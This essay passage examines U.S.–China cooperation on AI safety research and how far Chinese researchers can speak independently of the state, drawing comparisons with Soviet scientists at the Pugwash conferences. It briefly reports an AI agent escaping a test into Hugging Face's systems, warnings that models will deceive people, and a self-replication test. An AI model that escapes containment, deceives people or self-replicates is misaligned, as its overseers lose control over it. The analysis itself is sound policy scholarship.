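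Yaqi Li, a recent international relations graduate, offers a different explanation in an essay that was a runner-up in a contest run by a blog at the University of California San Diego. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) says that cooperation between governments collapsed while cooperation between researchers intensified. Li notes that private foundations could fund the research contacts, so they didn't depend on presidents as climate cooperation had. Both countries also face the same risks, and people who had worked together kept in touch when they changed jobs. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has held twelve rounds since 2019, through a pandemic and a trade war. In March 2026, staff of the Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan to compare the two countries' rules for frontier AI.

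These examples show that contact survived, but not that it grew. Most are meetings and joint statements, and studies of AI papers in general suggest that American and Chinese researchers are drifting apart once the field's growth is taken into account. Xiao, who takes part in such dialogues, says that chances for researchers from the two countries to meet directly have become "increasingly limited". The essay's pessimism about governments was also soon out of date. Li wrote that no bilateral framework for AI had followed the presidents' meeting in October 2025 and that there might not be one under Trump, but the two presidents agreed on one in May 2026.

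China Focus is more persuasive on why research seldom reaches officials. In Washington, the people who attend dialogues with Chinese scientists and the people who brief Congress on AI strategy mostly belong to different professional circles, with different funders. Nobody has the job of passing the Brookings–Tsinghua definitions to the American standards agency, NIST. Li proposes that NIST and TC260 appoint liaisons to the dialogues, and that governments hire more of the participants. China is already closer to this, since Zhou Bowen runs both a laboratory and a standards group.

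Rivalry seems to affect which advice governments take. The two governments have agreed on human control of nuclear weapons and started to discuss terrorists and emergency warnings, none of which requires either country to give up an advantage. They haven't agreed on anything that would slow one side's progress. Loss of control doesn't fit this pattern. It would hurt both countries, yet officials have given it less attention than misuse. CAICT's explanation, that loss of control isn't likely soon, is probably a large part of the reason.

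Recent events may test that explanation. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent got out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. People reportedly contained it with help from an open Chinese model from Z.ai. Haas expected officials to turn to experts after a shock like this. If such incidents continue and CAICT still ranks loss of control below leaking chatbots, doubts about likelihood will no longer be a good explanation, and Kalish's argument will look stronger.

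## Can Chinese researchers speak independently of the state?

Chinese researchers can say in public that AI might wipe out humanity, and they can disagree with one another about it. They have much less freedom to criticise what the Communist Party does with AI, and many of them need official permission to travel. Foreigners can therefore rely on their statements more on some subjects than on others.

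Haas argues that experts differ from officials and interest groups because their authority comes from what they know. Andrew Yao's signature on a statement is evidence that he shares a belief with Yoshua Bengio if he signed out of conviction, but it shows only what a ministry wants if he signed at its request. Haas expects experts to take government jobs, so holding an official post matters less than whether a scientist held the belief before the government did and whether he could safely have said something else.

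### What officials control

Chinese university presidents are generally Party officials, which Singer and colleagues say keeps research priorities in line with national objectives. The state also backs Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), and Chinese philanthropists give almost nothing to safety research, so a researcher who lost official favour might have nowhere else to continue the work. The best-known experts could also lose their advisory posts. Xue Lan advises the cabinet, and Zeng Yi sits on a national committee for AI governance.

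Chinese officials were controlling travel before they worried about AI. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, notes that they have held the passports of academics, public employees and managers of state companies for years. In March 2025 officials were also warning AI researchers and company leaders to avoid the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by GZERO Media (2025). They reportedly feared that the travellers would give away secrets, or that the Americans would detain them as bargaining chips, but there was no formal ban.

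The controls have since reached private companies. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said people doing advanced AI work at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval to go abroad. Nobody outside the government seems to know exactly which jobs the rule covers. A month earlier, officials had told Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore, and had stopped Manus's co-founders from leaving China.

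These measures are meant to protect technology, and there is no sign that officials designed them to silence safety researchers. But an Alibaba engineer who wants to speak at a workshop in Singapore may now need permission, and may avoid saying anything that would make it harder to get permission next time. Foreign colleagues will also meet only the people officials allow to travel. Senior academics have still been able to travel, including Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, who were in London in April 2026.

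Chinese researchers can't speak freely on some subjects. In May 2013 the South China Morning Post reported that officials had told universities not to teach seven subjects, including press freedom, civil rights and the Party's past mistakes. In AI, the main regulator sits directly under the Party's propaganda department, according to China Media Project, and its safety standards help to enforce censorship. None of the statements by Chinese experts that MIRI or Logogram collected criticises the government's use of AI. A researcher in Beijing who thought state surveillance was AI's greatest danger would have trouble saying so, and foreigners can't tell how many researchers hold this view. This makes Haas's criterion of shared values hard to check, because silence about surveillance could mean approval, indifference or caution.

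### Diplomacy, status and money

Sceptics can point out that when Chinese scientists talk about safety, their government looks responsible and gets invited to meetings. Singer and colleagues think these benefits were the main reason the government backed CnAISDA. The most suspicious view is that the scientists' warnings are a trick to make Western companies slow down while Chinese ones carry on.

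The blog Logogram examines whether Chinese researchers' warnings about AI are a trick aimed at foreigners, using public statements by BAAI chairman Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, and Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978. The blog's author thinks a trick is very unlikely. Many of the statements were speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted in English, so they would have done far more to alarm the Chinese public than to fool foreigners.

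The author is more cautious about what the statements reveal, because sensible people in China avoid contradicting Party guidelines and prominent ones sometimes repeat a message on officials' instructions. But when leaders haven't settled on a view, experts have "considerable leeway", so what they choose to say gives some indication of what they think.

The author also suggests that some Chinese experts may talk or publish about safety mainly to join "an ostensible global class of farsighted technical visionaries". This is more likely when their interest is recent and they have done little work on the subject. Zhang Bo also has a commercial reason to talk about safety, as he is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells protection for AI systems.

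By that standard, the three men differ. Huang has written about very advanced AI for a decade, but BAAI has produced relatively little safety research. He also claimed in 2025 that GPT-5 was late because of the 2023 letter calling for a pause, which he had signed. The author calls this implausible, since OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. Zhou began discussing safety in public more recently, but his laboratory does much of China's best work on testing for dangerous capabilities. The author is less impressed by the laboratory's "safe by design" model, SafeWork-R1, because its training looks fairly ordinary.

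Zhou's spending is better evidence of sincerity than anyone's speeches, because a scientist who only wanted to seem farsighted could do so for much less money. Still, people are often both vain and sincere, and many Western scientists enjoy being asked to warn the world.

### At home and abroad

Yao doesn't appear to say less about AI risk at home than abroad, judging by his warning at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai. A scientist who was performing for foreigners probably would, but the conference attracts many foreigners, so his speech there is only a partial test. In June 2025, according to MIRI, he warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and called for attention to existential risks. The next month he signed a statement with Western scientists that made much the same argument.

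Zeng is a clearer case. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke at the same meeting about keeping AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse" and making sure people could stop it. Both supported human control of AI, but Zeng's warning was much starker. The state-run Global Times published his warning the next day.

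Early in 2026 Zeng gave an interview to a commentator from People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper. China Daily published English excerpts in *Superintelligence development* (2026), under the words "Better slow than sorry". That April he joined a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders. According to a transcript published by Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, he said that there was no scientific evidence or "practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough" to avoid a catastrophe, and that he and Xue supported the call to stop superintelligence. He had made much the same argument in the People's Daily interview, where he said that today's safety methods would probably fail on such systems.

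This is good evidence that Zeng believes what he says. Party newspapers print his views, but that shows only that officials tolerate them, and China Daily added a note that the views were not necessarily its own. Official tolerance may have shrunk since then. In September 2026 China Daily attacked Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown as self-serving. If Zeng now repeated his own call in a Party newspaper, that would be even better evidence of his independence.

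Zhang Ya-Qin is harder to assess because there is much less on record of him warning a Chinese audience in his own words. He has, however, signed strong statements in Beijing and Shanghai as well as in Europe, and his institute at Tsinghua published the London statement in Chinese.

An expert can answer an official question without fully adopting its terms, as Xue did in an interview published by Pekingnology. The interviewer asked whether President Xi's approach to governance was about responding to problems early or preventing them altogether. Xue replied that it depended on the type of risk, without praising or questioning the approach.

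### Did the scientists worry first?

Some Chinese researchers have spoken independently of the state. In 2015, two years before the government published its national AI plan, Huang wrote an article about machines that might match or surpass the human brain. He was more hopeful than worried, but admitted that nobody knew whether people would meet "angels or devils". Zeng led the team that published the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019, according to *Yi Zeng (AI researcher)* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

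In 2021 Huang and six colleagues published a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence. It covers models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and machines that escape control, much as earlier Western papers had. According to Logogram, the paper is muddled. For example, it recommends evolutionary algorithms as a way to give AI human values and then says that this would be extremely difficult. This inconsistency is weak evidence that the state did not script the paper, since a ministry's text would probably have been more coherent.

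Huang and Zeng can't have been following an official campaign about catastrophic AI risk, because there wasn't one yet. Chinese officials were mostly concerned with political content at the time. Singer and colleagues trace worry about catastrophic risks among Chinese technical experts to at least the late 2010s. The Party leadership gave AI safety its most prominent endorsement in July 2024, and a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI only in April 2025.

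The dates are weaker evidence of independence for other researchers. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin became prominent on AI safety in 2023, when Chinese diplomats were also starting to discuss loss of control. Zhou says he has been thinking about artificial general intelligence since 2016, but he didn't talk publicly about safety until later.

A scientist who agrees with an official text may have influenced it rather than copied it. The acknowledgements in China's September 2025 safety framework include leading laboratories, universities and companies, according to the Carnegie Endowment, so a researcher who echoes the framework may be repeating an argument they made to its drafters.

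### Disagreement among Chinese experts

Chinese experts' views on AI vary more than they probably would if officials scripted them. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* quotes Mei Hong, a Peking University professor and former president of the China Computer Federation, who complained that people exaggerate isolated successes in AI and end up promising too much. In China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering describes large models as systems that calculate the most likely output and have no genuine perception. Despite these doubts about the machines' intelligence, he wants people to keep control of AI agents.

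Experts who take superintelligence seriously disagree about what to do. In a Fudan University paper, *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, Yang (2025) compares four scientific responses. One is Bengio's "scientist AI", roughly a system that explains the world without pursuing goals of its own. Yang says people often consider this overly idealistic, and finds that superalignment has a more solid logical basis. Huang signed the call for a pause in 2023 but later said the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield. In 2022 Zhang Bo dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to make weapons. Two years later, such misuse became one of the IDAIS red lines.

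Dong Ting of Tsinghua is the sharpest sceptic. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) asks why even survival can't unite humanity if the threat is truly existential, and answers that "AI risk is constructed" to suit whoever defines it. Dong still wants solid technical research and safeguards, but doubts that a single global framework is achievable or necessary. China Daily published the article even though Dong treats China's own talk of a "global public good" as another strategic story.

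Opinions vary too widely for there to be a single official position on extreme risks. But these experts risked little by disagreeing. Chinese officials had themselves warned against "disorderly competition and blind expansion" in AI, so Mei's complaint about hype was in line with official concerns. Dong presents the Chinese story as a challenge to Western dominance, and few officials would object to that. None of these experts opposed a policy that the leadership had clearly settled. A prominent scientist publicly attacking the travel rules, for example, would be much stronger evidence of independence.

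### The same test for Western researchers

Few people at the dialogues are quite the "disinterested scientists" who Noema hopes can correct the incentives of companies and governments. Sam Bowman works for Anthropic, and one of the Chinese signatories ran Zhipu. Dong criticises AI companies in terms a Western critic could have used, noting that OpenAI emphasises alignment with human goals, an area in which it is strong. Anthropic promotes "constitutional AI", in which a model learns to follow written principles, and claims special expertise in it. Other companies choose safety tests that make their own models look good.

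Company staff in the West also have reasons to keep quiet. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise it. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. Two years later, nearly a quarter of the people who signed the Pacing the Frontier letter did so anonymously, although some of their bosses had signed it.

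Western governments also put pressure on researchers. The founding director of the American AI safety institute resigned shortly after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. In February, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and in June the administration removed "safety" from the institute's name. Employees who wanted to study loss of control would have understood that the administration did not favor such work.

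The main difference between Western and Chinese researchers is that Western researchers can escape pressure on what they say by changing jobs. An engineer who resigns from OpenAI may lose a lot of money but can then join a university and say what she likes, whereas one who leaves Alibaba still lives under the government that controls his passport. Western employers also don't all discourage the same subjects, so a Berkeley professor can say what company staff won't, while in China the Party can forbid everyone to discuss a subject at once.

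The difference in freedom to speak is smaller on the subject of extinction, and may sometimes be reversed. The Party allows Zeng to say that nobody can make superintelligence safe. An engineer whose share value depends on selling the most advanced models might find that harder to say in public.

### What Soviet scientists could do at Pugwash

The Pugwash conferences are the best-documented test of whether scientists with little freedom can still have a useful exchange. *Between Pugwash and the Party-State* (2022) describes how Chinese scientists also took part in the early years, but the Soviet records are more revealing. The historian Fabian Lüscher used those records for a chapter in Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020).

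The Soviet Communist Party approved all four members of the delegation to the first conference, in 1957. One of them, officially a translator, was monitoring the meeting for the KGB. For the second conference, in Canada in 1958, the delegates received twelve pages of instructions to rally other scientists behind a ban on nuclear weapons and tests, and to use the launch of Sputnik in the argument. Their instructions for the third conference, in Austria that September, were to condemn American and British military action in the Middle East.

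The delegates to the Canadian meeting also had instructions about science. They were to say that nuclear weapons posed a radiation danger but civilian nuclear plants did not. Soviet research on low doses of radiation was just beginning, so the scientists had orders to sound certain about something they didn't know. Such orders damage an epistemic community more than a political speech does, because colleagues can ignore a speech but need to trust one another's findings.

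*Pugwash and the Bomb* (Spencer, 2007) also reports that the Soviet government refused to let some of the invited scientists attend, and that its interpreters sometimes altered what the others said. The physicist Peter Kapitza, who had defied Stalin's police chief, attended one meeting in Pugwash's first decade. Andrei Sakharov, a dissident who had helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb, couldn't attend until the late 1980s. *Two Letters to the Pugwash* reports that he wrote to Pugwash in 1982 instead, but his letter missed that year's meeting in Canada and reached the West only months later.

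Yet ideas still reached the Soviet leadership, often through the delegation's most loyal member. Aleksandr Topchiev was a Party man who ran much of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. At the 1958 meeting in Canada, the American physicist Leo Szilard suggested that a few Soviet and American scientists hold private talks about disarmament. Topchiev and two leaders of the Soviet nuclear programme took the idea to Nikita Khrushchev, and the Party leadership approved it within weeks. The talks didn't happen that year, but a renewed proposal in 1960 had more success.

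In 1959 Topchiev also passed the Party leadership a paper in which Szilard defended nuclear deterrence, contradicting the official Soviet policy of complete disarmament. Topchiev criticised the paper and advised against publishing it, so ordinary Soviet readers never saw the argument. Policymakers did read it, though they might not have if it had come from Sakharov.

Spencer finds "abundant evidence" that Pugwash influenced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and names two Soviet physicists in the movement who came to oppose missile defence. She is a long-time member of Canadian Pugwash and wants to believe it. But the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, writing for ISSF, a scholarly forum on international security, recalls that he also learned about the movement's effect on arms control policy from Soviet archives. Adler's case suggests that this influence worked alongside Soviet self-interest.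 Limited independence made the exchange slower and less honest, but didn't prevent it.

Chinese AI researchers appear to have more freedom than the early Soviet delegates did. They disagree with one another in print, and no one has found state instructions to Chinese participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety like the twelve pages the Soviet delegates received for a meeting. The lack of known instructions is limited evidence of independence, because historians found the Soviet ones in the archives only decades later.

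Foreigners can also check much of Chinese researchers' work, an advantage the Soviet delegates mostly lacked. Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open-weight model and repeat Pan Xudong's self-replication test at Fudan, without deciding whether Pan was free to report a different result. Nobody can check statements about how carefully Chinese companies or ministries handle their systems this way, so the speaker's lack of freedom matters far more for those statements.
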